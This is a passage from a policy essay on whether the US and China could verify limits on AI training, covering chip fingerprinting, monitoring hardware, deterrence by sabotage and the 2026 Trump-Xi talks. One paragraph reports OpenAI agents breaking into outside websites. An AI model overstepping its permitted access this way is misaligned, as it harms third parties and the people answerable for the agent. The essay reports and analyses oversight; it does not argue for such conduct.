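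But it is easier to see a cluster than to know what it is doing. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that answers customers' questions. Even inside, the difference is becoming less clear, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Counting chips is also less advanced than the argument suggests. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled to China is very wide, and even its low end is enough for 15 clusters of the size just described. Smugglers hide chips from the American government, whereas a Chinese government that had signed an agreement might help to count them, though it might also hide some itself.

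Limits on chips become less effective as methods improve. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation. If a treaty set a fixed limit on computation, developers could still build more capable models every year. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would have to inspect more and smaller sites. Developers can also spread training over several places, so inspectors could not rely on finding everything in one building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model using computers on three continents, but it took only about a thousandth of GPT-5's computation, so this doesn't show that anyone could hide a frontier model in the same way.

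### How inspectors might check a training run

Yonadav Shavit set out one of the first detailed schemes in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the data, code and settings for every large run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the recorded training to see whether the results matched. They could detect a secret run because its fingerprints would match no record.

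The inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would also learn little about the model, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal what it came from. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory relied on the same idea. But the sample is useful only if the inspectors know where all the chips are.

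In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify such rules this way, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

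Monitoring chips are hardest to secure against a government that owns the data centre. Secure chips usually have to withstand thieves and hackers, who have limited time and equipment, but a state that wanted to cheat could take thousands of chips apart in its own laboratories until it learned how to fake the readings. Each side would also worry about what the other might have hidden in the monitoring equipment. A device that can report on a data centre might also copy its secrets or switch it off, so a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a chip designed in California. The two countries might have to design and inspect the devices jointly, which would take years and may be too slow for a fast race.

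Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, drafted a much stricter treaty in November 2025. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one sixty-sixth of the estimate for GPT-5. The largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach that limit. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would undermine the limit. This restriction would be much harder to check than the chips, because a few people can test a new method on modest equipment, which is harder for inspectors to find than a room full of machines.

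Some measures introduced in 2026 for other purposes could form part of a verification system. Nvidia's tracking of its chips would help inspectors choose which chips to sample, but it would not show what the chips were doing. Foreign governments might also learn something from the White House Accord's outside auditors, if they trusted those auditors. The American plan for government-owned military data centres could make military AI slightly easier to distinguish from civilian AI, if the armed forces moved their work there from commercial sites. So far the armed forces also use commercial models, which makes the distinction harder.

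### Threatening sabotage instead

If inspections are too difficult, fear of sabotage might restrain both sides instead. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state would try to stop a rival that was close to superintelligence, because the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI and cause a disaster. The threatened state could start by hacking the project to ruin its training runs, and bomb the data centres if that failed. Each state expects this response from the other, so neither dares to pursue superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

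To supplement deterrence through fear, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, place data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake.

The main objection is that a state would have to know when to strike. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so it depends on an estimate of the rival's progress. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as the missile gap showed. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts on the first alarming report may attack a company that was training an ordinary commercial model. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, were among those who questioned the proposal soon after it appeared.

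Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a threat can work without a precise line. Many threats can, because a government unsure how far it can go may stop early. But it may also conclude that the threat is a bluff, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war both sides fear.

Sabotage has also tended to delay programmes without ending them. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret effort. The Stuxnet virus destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A delay might be useful if governments used it to negotiate, but the threat of sabotage makes negotiation harder. An honest list of data centres would give the rival a list of targets, and a state that expects an attack will bury or scatter its sites. In Coe and Vaynman's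 model, a state may use what its inspectors learn to carry out limited strikes. A strategy that relies on such strikes therefore gives the inspected state another reason to keep inspectors out.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders have so far chosen much more modest measures. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These points appear both in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, and in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The main difference between the two accounts is that the Americans now write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI".

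A channel for rival governments to contact each other about AI incidents doesn't need verification, because neither side promises to give anything up, but it could still prevent a war. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions the OpenAI agents that broke into outside websites, and quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. The same article quotes an investor who says the governments had yet to specify what counts as an incident or who would answer. In an earlier crisis, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

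Trump made clear in September that he would allow little access. He put the American lead at a year or more and told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking about cooperation in general, not inspections, but the same fear of disclosure has ended many arms talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military AI, the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. The two sides agreed to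 draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not one specific to AI.

The most specific result came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

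Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

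Few military promises would be harder to check. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it within a second. To find out, an inspector would need to examine the command systems, which are among the last things a state would show a rival. Each side might keep the promise anyway, since generals don't usually want to lose control of their forces, but there is some temptation to break it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A state could then break the promise gradually, without anyone in its government deciding to.

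Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing at the meeting suggested otherwise. The two presidents' next opportunity to say what they had agreed was the G20 summit in Miami in December.
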